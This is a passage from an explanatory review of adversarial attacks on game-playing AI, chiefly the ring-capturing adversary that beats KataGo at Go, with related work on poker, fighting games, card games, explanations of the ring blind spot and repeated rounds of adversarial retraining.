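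The Go result counts against the narrow top, at least up to KataGo's level. In the strict version of the model, every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, so a circle can exist only within a single layer. The adversary, KataGo and the novice form a circle, so they all belong to one layer. Anyone who loses to KataGo and beats the novice belongs there too, because adding them only lengthens the circle. That includes almost every Go player between a novice and the world champion, so a player's skill can't be inferred from being in that layer.

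The looser claim, that cycles (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) become rarer as play improves, may hold if one counts only players who are trying to be good at the game. The samples consist largely of such players. A chess site's records don't include someone who trains for years to beat one particular opponent and gets worse against everyone else. Cycles may look rare among strong players because the samples leave out these exploiters. Cycles have to be rare at the very highest level, since perfect play can't be beaten, but KataGo is evidently some way below that level.

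Czarnecki and colleagues mention that large projects had already run into exploitable strategies, and they suggest that circles may trouble learning algorithms more than they trouble people.

### Attacks on poker programs and AlphaZero

Poker researchers were measuring their programs' worst-case performance before anyone attacked KataGo. In 2016 Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling tested the leading no-limit poker programs with a method called local best response. The attacker has access to the program's strategy, so it can work out from each bet how likely the program is to hold each possible hand. It then chooses its own action by looking a short way ahead, typically assuming that both sides will check and call for the rest of the hand.

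Timbers and colleagues report that the attacker's basic form won between 0.5 and 0.8 big blinds per hand against Slumbot, one of the strongest programs of the time. They report that it won about 4 when Lisý and Bowling restricted it to checking or calling until the third round of betting. A player who folds every hand loses only the forced bets, which are half a big blind in one seat and a whole one in the other, or 0.75 on average. Slumbot lost about five times that much to the restricted attacker. The difference between the two results shows how loose a lower bound can be when the attacker is not well chosen.

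Programs like Slumbot prepared their strategy in advance for a simplified game, in which many similar hands or bets counted as the same. DeepStack, a 2017 program, instead recalculates its strategy during each hand, and local best response could not beat it. That is good evidence of progress, although it only rules out one rather simple attacker.

Timbers and colleagues built an attacker that does not depend on knowledge of poker. It combines a neural network with tree search and uses the victim's own policy to predict the victim's moves, much as the adversary in Go does. They first tested it on games small enough for exploitability to be calculated exactly, where it found between 95% and almost 100% of the exploitability of approximate equilibrium strategies. They then tested it against copies of AlphaZero that play Go.

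Two copies of the program learned from different targets. The first learned to predict the final result of each game, as in the original AlphaZero, and the second learned from the program's own estimate 25 steps later. The second copy won about 77% of the games between them, a lead of 207 Elo points. But the attacker won roughly 40% of its games against the second copy and only 20% against the first, so a developer choosing by head-to-head results would have picked the copy that was easier to attack.

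Neither figure proves that a copy is exploitable, since the attacker lost more games than it won. The attacker did much better when it trained first against AlphaZero without search and then against AlphaZero with search increased in steps. According to Wang and colleagues, it then won 90% of games against AlphaZero with no search and 65% against AlphaZero with 800 visits. They estimate that AlphaZero at 800 visits plays at least as well as a top-200 professional. This is weaker evidence than the defeat of KataGo, but it comes from a different team and a different program. Timbers and colleagues measured the weakness and did not try to repair it.

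### Weaknesses that people found by playing

Long before these attacks, chess players looked for positions that computers misjudged. In a famous 2008 blitz game, the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, then the strongest chess program. He locked the pawns together so that neither side could make progress, gave up material, and moved his pieces back and forth. A chess game is a draw if each side makes fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Rybka's evaluation had it ahead on material, so it opened up the position to avoid the draw, and lost. Many far weaker human players would have recognized the deadlock and settled for the draw.

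Deeper search and evaluations learned by neural networks have since made chess engines much better at blocked positions. Engines still have some trouble with fortresses, positions in which the side with less material can hold out indefinitely. In these positions, an engine may show a large advantage that it can never turn into a win.

In the strategy video game StarCraft II, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat the professional known as MaNa five times in a row in matches shown in January 2019. He then won a live game against a newer version, which had to move its view around the map as a human does. He kept flying a few units to AlphaStar's base, and each time its army turned back, so its attack never reached him. OpenAI Five, which plays the team game Dota 2, beat the reigning world champions that April and then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public within a few days. Czarnecki and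 colleagues nevertheless list exploits that human players found in it. People have had years to experiment on KataGo, but the public had only a few days with OpenAI Five, so its record is little evidence of how it would have fared against patient opponents.

*VGC-Bench* (2025) provides a more recent case from Pokémon's official competitive format, which allows an enormous number of possible teams. The best program, restricted to a single team, won all five matches against an intermediate player, two of five against an advanced player, and some games against an expert who had qualified for the world championships. According to the feedback, the program is very strong at first but gets noticeably worse in certain situations, and strong players learn to beat it after enough games in a row, which a score from a few first meetings would not have shown.

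The researchers also trained attackers against the best program for each of four team-set sizes. Every attacker started as a program that imitated human play and won approximately 100% of its games after three million steps of training.

People can also look for weaknesses without playing whole games. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) studies TiZero, a program that plays a football video game. The method divides the pitch into 160 cells and, for each ball position, searches for situations where TiZero does much worse than a reference program. One situation it found involves the offside rule. Finding such a situation does not by itself show that an opponent could bring it about in play, and the same was true of the hand-made Go position that started the attack on KataGo.

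### Nim, where the perfect strategy is known

Bei Zhou and Søren Riis found a different kind of failure in Nim, a children's game with several heaps of counters. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Finding this failure doesn't require an attacker, because mathematicians have known the perfect strategy for over a century.

The strategy is to write the size of each heap in binary and count the ones in every column. If all the counts are even, the player to move loses against perfect play. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5, the binary numbers are 011, 100 and 101. The column counts are two, one and two, so the player to move can win by cutting the heap of 3 down to 1. This leaves 001, 100 and 101, and all the counts are even.

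Zhou and Riis used the AlphaZero method to train programs to play Nim. The programs learned the game with a few small heaps, but learning slowed dramatically as the board grew. Their explanation is that a player who sees only part of a Nim position can tell almost nothing about who is winning. For example, if two heaps hold 4 and 5 and a third is hidden, the position is lost for the player to move if the hidden heap holds 1, and won if it holds any other number. In chess or Go, a player who sees half of the board can usually judge fairly well who is ahead, and a network can build up its judgment from such partial clues.

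This is a broad weakness, not a blind spot in an otherwise excellent player. It shows that success at Go does not carry over to every game with simple rules, even one that a person can learn to play perfectly in an afternoon.

### Training against a population of opponents

If training a program against its latest copy leaves weaknesses, one remedy is to train it against many opponents. Fictitious self-play does this in the simplest way, by drawing opponents at random from all earlier versions of the program. A more elaborate method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), keeps a table of how every version does against every other. It calculates the mix of versions that is hardest for any version in the table to beat, trains a new program to beat that mix, adds the new program to the table, and repeats.

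In rock-paper-scissors, PSRO finishes quickly. It starts with only rock, then adds paper. The best mix of rock and paper is to play paper all the time, so it adds scissors. The best mix of all three is the equal one, nothing beats it, and the process stops. In a large game, the step that trains the new program may miss an attack. That attack then never enters the table, and the mix seems safer than it is.

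AlphaStar's final version used a third approach, league training. A main program plays against itself and earlier members of the league. Other programs, called exploiters, train specifically to beat the main program or the league as a whole, and the main program then has to learn to beat them. In effect, this makes attacks like the one on KataGo a permanent part of training. Wang and colleagues say that PSRO and league training may both be more robust than self-play but require more computation.

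The doctoral thesis *Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026) compared these methods in the fighting game Street Fighter II, with both players controlling the same character. It also included two forms of independent learning, in which each side trains against the other's current version. Ding then froze the highest-rated program from each method and trained an attacker against it. The two figures in each cell are for programs playing on the left and the right of the screen.

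| Training method | Best Elo rating | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learning | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| Independent learning at two speeds | 1080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| League training | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |

League training produced much stronger players. On the left side, its best program was 600 Elo points above the one from independent learning, after about fourteen times as many training steps. This advantage almost disappeared against a dedicated attacker. Ding interprets the results as a small gain in robustness, since a program trained only against the game's built-in opponent lost 99% of the time. However, no method came close to an equilibrium. People could also beat the programs fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as staying on the defensive and kicking low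 at the right moment.

These programs were not superhuman. The game's built-in opponent, with ratings of 1395 and 1541, beat most of them. The experiment therefore shows that population training can fail for programs of modest strength trained on a modest budget, but not what the same methods would do for a program as strong as KataGo.

Results were similar in a smaller fighting game. In *FootsiesGym*, McDonald, Tsang and Kerr (2026) used four methods to train programs to play *Footsies*, which reduces the genre to movement, blocking and a few attacks. One method, EMAgnet, holds the program close to an average of its own recent versions. Its programs beat those from both variants of a standard method, but trained attackers exploited them most consistently. Programs that practised mainly against the past versions they tended to lose to beat all the others, and their exploitability did not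 differ significantly from that of the standard ones. McDonald and colleagues tuned the methods only roughly, so the order of the methods may not hold up, but the finding that ranking by results differs from ranking by exploitability does carry over.

Looking ahead during play seems to help more. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, Rubin (2026) studied Legends of Code and Magic, a card game designed for competitions between programs. The champion, ByteRL, plays directly from its network, without search. Haluška and Schmid had trained an attacker that beat it about 90% of the time. Rubin repeated the attack and got a win rate of 90.1%, then used the same procedure against his own program, which samples sets of cards its opponent may hold and searches for the plan that does best on average across them.

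Rubin's program and ByteRL were closely matched in ordinary games, but the attacker won only 62% of its games against a version of Rubin's program that sampled 16 possibilities, and 69% against one that sampled 64. As in Go, search removed much of the attacker's advantage but not all of it. This is surprising because the program's search is theoretically unsound. It plans as though it will know the hidden cards later, which a clever opponent might be expected to exploit. Taking more samples did not make the program safer.

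None of these card and fighting games has produced the cycle of results found in Go, where the attacker beats the AI, the AI beats human amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker. An attacker that beats ByteRL, for example, might therefore simply be a better player of the game.

### Where exploitability is low

The best evidence that blind spots are avoidable comes from limit Texas hold'em. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues at the University of Alberta announced that they had essentially solved the two-player game. Their strategy loses less than a thousandth of a big blind per hand to a best response. The game is small enough to calculate this figure exactly, so it covers every possible opponent and rules out any blind spot worth exploiting.

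The program uses a form of counterfactual regret minimisation. It plays against itself and, at every decision, calculates how much better each of the other actions would have done. It adds up these differences, called regrets, and in later rounds chooses actions with higher total regret more often. This is also self-play, but it comes with a guarantee that, in a two-player zero-sum game, the average of all the program's strategies approaches a Nash equilibrium. The game is also small enough for the program to visit every decision.

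Go is far too large for that. Neural networks can replace the table of regrets, and other methods keep some of the theory but give up the exact calculation. DeepNash, which DeepMind presented in 2022, plays Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces whose game tree is about 10^175 times the size of Go's, according to Wang and colleagues. Training penalizes DeepNash for moving away from a reference strategy. Once its strategy settles, that strategy becomes the new reference and training starts again. In small games, this process provably leads to an equilibrium instead of cycling between strategies. DeepNash won 84% of its ranked online games against expert human players. But a win rate against people only measures average performance, and Stratego is too large to calculate the worst case exactly.

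There are also signs that plain self-play can reduce exploitability. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The researchers trained attackers against versions of Solly from different stages of its training. The attacker earned about 1.0 units per round against an early version and about 0.25 against more advanced ones. The attackers used a small network, so some of the drop may only mean that the remaining mistakes were too hard for them to find. Even so, making weaknesses harder to find is an improvement in practice.

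Today's chess engines are harder to judge. They are so far above human players that nobody expects to repeat Nakamura's win over Rybka, and there are reasons to think they are harder to exploit than KataGo. A chess engine that misjudges a position can often still draw. If perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, an engine that misreads many positions but never loses has an exploitability of zero. Stockfish also examines far more positions than an AlphaZero-style program, so it relies less on a network's initial judgment of which moves to consider.

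Neither point is a measurement of exploitability, and an engine's rating can't replace one, since KataGo's weakness with rings of stones didn't show in its rating. The direct test would be to train an adversary against a frozen engine, using the methods that worked on KataGo. Leela Chess Zero is the natural choice because it follows the AlphaZero recipe and anyone can download its networks.

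## Why Go programs misjudge ring-shaped groups

David Wu thinks that KataGo miscounts the liberties of a ring. He proposed this explanation in 2023 in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, and other researchers have since tested parts of it. The explanation is based on the kind of neural network that KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo all used.

### Counting by passing messages

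These networks are convolutional, which means they keep a set of numbers for every point on the board and revise them layer by layer. In each layer, a point receives information only from itself and the eight points around it, so information crosses the board one point per layer. Wu compares this to the game of telephone. KataGo's network also pools some information over the whole board, but this summary can't show which stones connect to which.

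To judge whether a large group is safe, the network needs a rough count of its liberties, which may be far apart. Wu suggests that the layers learn to pass running counts along the connected stones. Suppose a group runs from east to west, and one of its stones has a single liberty, to the north. If this stone receives a count of three from the east and one from the west, it adds its own liberty to each, passing four to the west and two to the east. Its total is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, which is correct for the whole group. The method works for any group that branches without closing on itself, because only one route connects any two stones, so each stone counts each liberty once.

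A ring has no end where the count could stop. Consider a hypothetical ring of sixteen black stones with three liberties, each next to a different stone, and follow only the counts that travel clockwise. After sixteen layers, the count at any stone has gone around the ring once and correctly stands at three. But nothing marks it as complete, so it continues around the ring, adds the same three liberties again, and reaches six after thirty-two layers. If the white stones around the ring have four liberties, Black is about to lose the race, but a network that counts six for the ring will rate the race as an easy win for Black and play elsewhere. If one stone were removed from the ring, the problem would disappear, because a count that starts at one end of a line stops at the other.

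A real network is much messier than this, since each layer learns its step separately. Small rings should cause no trouble, because the stones around a one-point eye fit within the reach of a few layers and such shapes are very common in the training games.

### Two counting rules that almost always agree

Wu describes two rules that a network might learn. The correct one is to count the different empty points that touch the group. The other is to go from stone to stone without turning back, add up the empty points next to each stone, and subtract something wherever the group touches the same empty point from more than one side. Without the subtraction, an empty point in the crook of an L-shaped group would count twice, because it touches two of the group's stones. A network can make this correction locally because the two stones are close together.

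The correct rule is easier to state than the other but harder to compute, because the network has to keep a record of the stones and points it has already counted. Similarly, a routine that walks through a set of connected items is shorter and uses less memory if it keeps no list of where it has been, but it fails when the items form a loop.

Training would push a network towards the correct rule if the two rules often disagreed. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt arise in fewer than 0.1% of natural games. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years. If Wu's estimate also holds for self-play, fewer than about 57,000 of the 56.6 million games behind KataGo's 2022 network contained such a ring. That may be too few to teach the correct rule, because those games cover many different tactical situations. The correct rule also needs extra capacity,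 which the network could use to improve its play in the other 99.9% of games.

Wu said he was more than 70% confident in the general idea of this account, that a network built from local steps was trained on too few rings to learn a harder rule. He allowed that the details of the counting might be wrong.

### Breaking the ring

The explainer questioned whether this was the full explanation, because KataGo correctly solves simpler life-and-death problems in which a group has liberties inside it. Wu replied that this supported his view, since KataGo handles interior liberties well and fails consistently only when there is a large ring.

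He had also taken positions that KataGo misjudged and edited them so that the ring no longer joined up but the group inside was still trapped. One way to break the ring is a crosscut, in which two black and two white stones occupy opposite corners of a small square, so that neither pair is connected. After these edits, the misjudgement consistently went away. It made no difference whether most of the ring's liberties lay outside it or between it and the group inside.

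Wang and colleagues made a stricter comparison, using a pair of positions in which swapping the colours of two stones completes or breaks the ring. The swap leaves the score, the best moves, and the liberties and safety of every group unchanged. Many versions of KataGo's network still evaluated the two boards very differently. This is strong evidence that the closed shape itself causes the error. It doesn't prove that the network counts liberties twice, because a network that had learned to treat closed loops as safe would make the same mistake.

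KataGo also misjudges some rings that still have one stone missing, which is harder to explain because a count that follows connected stones should stop at the gap. Wang and colleagues suggest that the network probably treats these as rings already. It may treat stones that it predicts will connect as if they were connected, as human players often do. The adversary's earlier method, which beat KataGo only when KataGo did not search, also targeted large groups with few liberties, and most of those groups were not rings. So the network's trouble with counting probably extends beyond rings, and rings are the case in which search fails to correct for it.

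### What the network computes

Wang and colleagues also examined the numbers the network computes before its output. Each layer has 256 channels, each a grid with one number for every point on the board. The team gave the network pairs of nearly identical positions, one with a closed ring and one with a broken ring, and compared the channels. At layer 26, out of about forty, two or three channels differed across the entire board.

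The same channels stood out when the team gave one ring position to the 2022 network and to a later version trained on rings. As a control, they moved a stone in a position where the ring was already broken, without closing it, and the channels showed nothing unusual. When the ring was closed but the group was safe for other reasons, the difference was visible but fainter.

Part of the network therefore responds specifically to closed rings, and training on rings changes that part. However, the 2022 network and the retrained one already differ noticeably from around layer 16, and more sharply from layer 21 or 22, so the difference at layer 26 may only reflect a mistake made earlier. Wang and colleagues compared the channels without altering them, so their work doesn't show whether the channels cause the misjudgement. A difference that appears this late is consistent with information travelling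 a long way around a ring, but also with many other explanations.

Haoxing Du, who had studied Leela Zero's network, wrote in the 2023 discussion that one group had made little progress on a problem related to liberty counting. She thought a rough explanation of the ring failure was probably not that hard to find. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* shows that this kind of work is possible. It traces Leela Zero's judgement of ladders, which are chases that zigzag across the board, to a very small set of components that cause it. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparable study of rings.

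### A program without convolutions

If convolution causes these errors, a different kind of network should make fewer of them. Tseng and colleagues tested this with a vision transformer, a design from image recognition that lets all parts of the board exchange information within a single layer, so liberty counts would no longer have to pass from stone to stone. Wu had said in 2023 that he did not know whether a transformer would have less trouble with rings.

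Other researchers had trained transformers on Go games played by humans and convolutional programs, which might have passed on the blind spot. Tseng and colleagues trained theirs entirely through self-play. The network had 16 layers and took 563 GPU-days to train. According to *Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website, its estimated rating with 32,768 visits a move was 3877, comparable to the strongest professionals and just short of superhuman. With 65,536 visits a move, it won two of three games against professionals.

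At that same setting, the program lost 78% of its games to a version of the cyclic adversary that the team had trained further against it. Kellin Pelrine also beat it by hand using a ring-shaped group. The program misjudged such groups even on 11-by-11 boards.

Without further training, the original adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. The transformer is well below top human level at that setting, but a novice should still win almost no games against it. The adversary had never played a transformer, and its search still predicted KataGo's moves rather than the transformer's. In the four wins that *Vision transformer* lists, the adversary won by between 86.5 and 130.5 points, the kind of margin that comes from capturing a huge group.

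Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not the cause of the weakness, though they allow that a much deeper transformer or some other design might not have it. The experiment rules out the simplest version of the theory, that Go programs misjudge rings only because convolutions pass information locally. One commenter, gwern, had suggested something similar and withdrew it in the comments on *Beyond the Board*, the team's post about these experiments. The other half of Wu's account is still possible, because a transformer can also learn a rule that is right for almost every position in its training games and wrong for rings.

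The design of the network may still affect how bad the problem is. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a hybrid that alternates convolutional and transformer blocks. Its average squared error in judging whether rings were alive was 1.07, compared with 2.58 for a purely convolutional network. The cyclic adversary then played 720 games from 24 openings taken from its earlier games against KataGo, and its success rate fell from 70.44% to 23.91%. Some of that drop may not reflect better judgment of rings, because the adversary trained on KataGo and also does much worse against Leela Zero, which shares the blind spot. The lower error is better evidence because it doesn't depend on how well the adversary predicts its opponent.

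KataGo released transformer networks in 2026. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports much stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights, but this is not a test on ring-shaped groups. Such a test would have to separate the effect of the new design from that of any training on ring positions.

### Self-play, or learning in general

Tseng and colleagues think two possible causes remain, self-play training and deep learning in general, and that self-play is more likely. A program that only plays opponents of equal strength that choose moves the same way may have little incentive to explore, and can settle on a faulty way of judging which groups are in danger.

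With rings, the fault could sustain itself through self-play. Suppose Black forms a ring that White could capture. White is a near-copy of Black and also rates the ring as safe, so it doesn't try to capture it. The ring survives, Black wins, and the result goes into the training data as evidence that the ring was safe. To correct the mistake, White would have to play a series of moves that both copies rate as pointless. The random noise in self-play might produce one such move but will seldom produce all of them.

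The adversary's network suggests that a convolutional network can learn a good deal about rings when it sees enough of them. It has the same kind of design as KataGo's network and is far smaller, but it trained on games full of rings. It learned to set up and capture them, and its estimates of who was winning were steadier than KataGo's. Wang and colleagues suspect that the adversary still misjudges some rings, so its advantage may be limited to the kinds it creates.

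Wu argued in the *Beyond the Board* discussion that knowledge of one kind of ring doesn't carry over well to others. Rings differ in size, in whether they contain an eye and how big it is, in whether the group inside is alive, and in how many liberties all the neighbouring groups have, so the number of possible situations is enormous. Ordinary races between groups also vary enormously, but they come up all the time in self-play, so the program explores them reasonably well. What it learns from them apparently doesn't help it enough with rings.

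The transformer's one loss to a professional also suggests that the training method is the cause. Ryan Li beat it with the "flying dagger", a complicated corner opening that had troubled earlier Go programs. KataGo's developers had dealt with this opening by adding hand-made positions to its training, but the transformer was trained without them. Li agreed to avoid the opening in the rematch, and the transformer won. This is only one game, but it shows that a second known weakness also occurs in a program with a different kind of network and the same kind of training.

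Another blind spot, unrelated to rings, suggests a more general cause. In the "gift attack", KataGo gives away two stones because it expects to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. Wu found that the network's raw predictions in these positions stay the same whichever version of the rule is in force. He points out that the version almost never matters, and that the shape is usually harmless in ordinary games. His best guess is that the network has overgeneralised from the harmless cases. As with rings, a simple generalisation fits nearly all the data, and the exceptions are too rare to correct it.

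That could happen with any training data in which the exceptions are rare, including human games. Self-play would then worsen the problem without causing it. To test this, one could train a network only on human games and see how it judges ring-shaped groups. If it judged them as badly as KataGo does, self-play could not be the whole explanation.

### Why search does not correct the error

Search can correct the value network's misjudgment of a ring if it reaches the ring's capture. But a real search stops well before the end of the game and uses the value network to estimate who is winning. If White's capture is eight moves away and the search stops after five, the ring is still on the board in the last position searched, and the value network rates that position as a win for Black. Averaging thousands of such lines doesn't help, because they can all contain the same error.

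The search also spends few visits on the line that would reveal the mistake. When Black seems certain to win after any move, the average values in KataGo's selection formula are nearly equal, so visits are spread roughly in proportion to the policy network's probabilities. If the policy network gives the move that saves the ring a probability of 0.1%, that move gets about four of 4,096 visits. Those four visits don't make the move stand out, because the value network predicts a Black win after every other move too.

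To discover that the other moves lose, the search has to find White's capture. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that White needs four particular moves and the policy network gives each of them 5%. At first, only about one visit in 160,000 will follow White's whole plan. If White needs a fifth such move, the figure is about one in 3.2 million. These figures exaggerate the difficulty a little, because once a visit reaches the capture, the search rates White's last move higher and visits it more often. But Black can play elsewhere in many ways between White's moves. Each creates a separate branch, and finding the capture in one branch does little to correct the others.

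Wang and colleagues found signs of this even in very short traps. They took six positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits a move. In each, the capture came only three moves after the decisive mistake. With 5,000 visits, KataGo still chose a losing move in all six. It found a correct move in two of them with 50,000 visits and in five with 500,000. In the sixth, it still failed with a million visits but found a correct move with 2.5 million. Three moves is a very short distance for a Go program to look ahead, so the depth of the trap can't be the only obstacle, and the network was directing the search away from the correct moves.

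The gift attack is also only two or three moves deep, which Wu says is why search corrects misjudgments of it more easily than misjudgments of rings. Attacks on rings can be deeper, and the final version of the cyclic adversary learned to complete its traps while most of the lines KataGo searched still ended with the ring on the board.

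## Attempts to remove the weakness

If KataGo misjudges rings because its training games contain too few of them, the obvious repair is to add more. Training a system on the attacks that beat it is called adversarial training. KataGo's developers began doing this in December 2022, after Wang's team told them about the cyclic attack, and Tseng and colleagues later did much more of it. Both repairs stopped the attacks they targeted, but new attacks then beat the repaired programs.

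### Three standards for a repair

No one expects perfect play, so a repair needs some other standard. Tseng and colleagues propose three.

One standard is that the program should make no blunder that a person would avoid. In this test, a hypothetical observer who knows everything about the game can hand some of the program's decisions to a human player of ordinary skill. The program fails if the observer can pick moments when that player would consistently and deliberately do substantially better. The observer picks the moments because a player who had to spot the program's mistakes unaided would need to be nearly as good as the program. The player must do better deliberately so that lucky habits don't count. For example, a beginner who wastes moves capturing dead stones may happen to save a ring of stones, but will lose that protection after learning to play better.

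Another standard is that training an attacker should take a lot of computation. The measure is the least computation needed to train an attacker with a given win rate, if the attacker uses no more computation per move than its victim. Each successful attack sets only an upper limit on this minimum, since an attack that needs less computation may always exist. A copy of the program would win half its games against the original, so training an attacker with a 50% win rate never needs more computation than training the program did. The informative figure is therefore the attacker's training computation as a fraction of the victim's.

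The last standard, which Tseng and colleagues call more speculative, is that extra search should help the program recover from its mistakes. They compare how fast extra search improves its results against the adversary and against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. If extra search helps much less against the adversary, the program has a problem that search doesn't easily fix.

Go seems like a favourable domain for meeting these standards, because the attacker can only make legal moves, the program is far stronger than any human in normal play, and a novice can learn to defend against the cyclic attack from a short explanation.

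### Training from ring positions

KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions based on the original adversary's strategy. Online players contributed other ring positions, and the share of games started this way grew to a few tenths of a percent. Ordinary self-play produces too few rings, so starting with one already on the board provides game results that can correct the network's estimates.

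Two months into the training, Wu reported in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* that the network's predictions had changed greatly in many of these positions and were still improving, though it was learning some kinds of ring more slowly. After several hundred million more training steps, the original adversary was winning far less often, and it eventually stopped winning.

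But an attacker can also keep training. *Early adversarial training*, a page on the attack project's website, reports that the team continued training its original adversary against the updated networks, and that the adversary beat them. Tseng and colleagues then did the same with later versions of KataGo. The last column of the table counts all of each adversary's training, including the original run.

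| KataGo network | Win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate at 65,536 visits | Adversary's training, as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 47% | not reported | 13% |
| December 2023 | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 9% |

Each row has a different adversary, so the rising win rates don't show that KataGo was getting worse. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network also won 35% of its games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits. The adversary built for the December network won only 27%, despite training almost four times as long after the two runs separated. The December network therefore had a weakness that its own adversary had not learned to exploit, and the 27% figure understated how vulnerable it was.

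In February 2024 the developers added positions from the December attack to KataGo's training. By May, the December adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. The team then trained the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network for another 293 GPU-days, this time against the May 2024 network. This extra training, less than 1% of what KataGo had received by then, produced the 75% and 56% figures in the table. The new adversary still captures rings, but they are bigger and more oblong.

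The repair made the attack harder for people. Kellin Pelrine, who had won 14 of 15 games with the original method, studied the December 2023 adversary and then failed more than 20 times before beating the repaired network at 512 visits. According to *Positional adversarial training*, which annotates his games, KataGo kept detecting the danger in time. He succeeded by making his last threat look like an ordinary capture that any player would want. The method with the bigger ring was easier, and he used it to beat the same network at 4,096 visits on his third try.

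### The gift attack

To look for weaknesses other than rings, Tseng and colleagues started another adversary from an early snapshot of the original run, taken before it had settled on attacking rings. After training against the December 2023 network, the new adversary won 91% of its games at 512 visits, well into the superhuman range. Its training used 6% as much compute as KataGo's.

The attack depends on positional superko, the rule against repeating an earlier board position. Suppose KataGo plays White and has one stone inside Black's area. It adds a second stone beside the first, and Black captures both. If White then played where its first stone had been, it would capture the black stone that made the capture. But this would restore the position from before White added the second stone, so the rule forbids it. White has to play elsewhere, and Black can then complete an eye.

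The adversary arranges the board so that this eye saves a large group that was otherwise dead. In one annotated game, KataGo first offers two stones at move 206, when doing so is still harmless. At move 263, the adversary makes one eye for its dead group. KataGo offers two more stones at move 344, and by move 347 the group has its second eye and is alive. The same thing happens on the other side of the board from move 366, and KataGo loses the game, although it had estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24.

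The gift would be a mistake even if the recapture were legal, because it would gain nothing. KataGo's network receives an input that marks moves forbidden by superko, but the recapture becomes illegal only after Black has taken the two stones, so the mark presumably comes too late to prevent the gift.

More search largely defeats this attack. Pelrine reproduced it against KataGo without search, but failed in several attempts at 256 and 512 visits, where KataGo didn't offer the stones. After the developers added gift positions to the training, the adversary lost all 200 of its test games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits. Wu found that older networks misjudge the gift positions too, so the adversary had probably done much worse against some of them only because it was specialised in steering the December network into those positions.

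### Nine rounds of attack and repair

KataGo's developers had to balance resistance to rings against the program's other purposes. Tseng and colleagues put robustness first. They started with the 2022 network, which had not been trained on ring positions, and the adversary that had beaten it, then alternated between two stages.

In the repair stage, the network played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill. These were whole games, so nobody had to compose positions by hand. The stage ended when the network's win rate against the adversary stopped rising. In the attack stage, the adversary trained against a frozen copy of the repaired network, which searched very little at first and then progressively more. The team went through both stages nine times.

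With each repair, the network soon won more than 95% of its games against the targeted adversary at 256 visits, although it seldom reached 100%. With only four visits, it often still lost. It kept its defences against all the earlier adversaries, probably because its training data still included games from every previous round.

The final network became weaker at ordinary play as a result. With 4,096 visits on each side, the unrepaired 2022 network won 66% of games against it, a lead of about 115 Elo points. Both remain far stronger than any human at that setting.

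The ninth adversary, which no repair had yet addressed, won 59% of its games against the final network at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. In training, it had never faced an opponent using more than 512 visits. All the training that led to it, including the original adversary's, took 26% as much computation as the final network. The network's total includes the computation used to train the earlier adversaries.

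This adversary had trained against every intermediate version of the network, an advantage an outsider would lack. The team therefore trained another adversary against only the final version, starting from the same early snapshot as the gift attack. It used less than 5% as much training computation as the victim, and won 81% of its games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits.

*Iterated adversarial training* calls this the "atari" attack, because the adversary leaves many of its stones one move from capture. The adversary leads KataGo to build a ring that includes bamboo joints, which are two pairs of stones separated by two empty points. If the opponent plays on one of these points, the owner can connect on the other, so the shape is normally very secure. The adversary surrounds the ring and then threatens to split a joint. KataGo could save the ring by capturing one of the exposed stones,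 but it connects the joint instead. This fills one of the ring's last liberties, and the adversary captures the whole ring. Another new adversary, which passes on its first few moves for unknown reasons, had similar results of about 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

The low win rates at 4,096 visits are the best evidence that the repair helped, since the original adversary had won 97% against the unrepaired network at that setting. They may also mean that the new attackers got stuck in training. The "atari" adversary had stopped improving by the end of its run, but the original adversary had also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a method that worked against deep search. Adam Gleave recalls in the comments on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* that the team considered cancelling the original adversary's run, but let it continue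 because some processors were idle. The ninth adversary won 42% at 65,536 visits, which proves that the final network can lose even when it searches deeply.

None of the repaired networks met the standard on blunders. Against every ring attack, an amateur could capture the small group inside the ring before the ring died. Against the gift attack, an amateur would only need to avoid offering the stones. The attackers also needed far less training than their victims. Results on the third standard were mixed. Extra search helped a great deal against the gift and "atari" attacks, but against the strongest ring adversaries it helped less than it would have against a copy of the same program.

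### One bug or an endless supply

Readers of the original result disagreed about how much a repair would accomplish. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* says that KataGo's understanding might be nearly right, with "one or two bugs that some adversarial training could iron out", or might contain so many errors that fixing some would always leave others for a new adversary to find. In the discussion of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, one commenter called the attack a curiosity that new training would almost certainly fix. Another doubted that anyone holding this view would bet at a thousand to one that 50 researcher-years of searching would turn up nothing else, and asked for testable predictions.

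The two views predict different things. If there is one bug, a network that trains on enough rings should learn the general rule and handle kinds of ring it has never seen. New attacks should then have to use something unrelated to rings, and should be much harder to find. If the supply of weaknesses is endless, each repair should leave another that is about as hard to find as the last.

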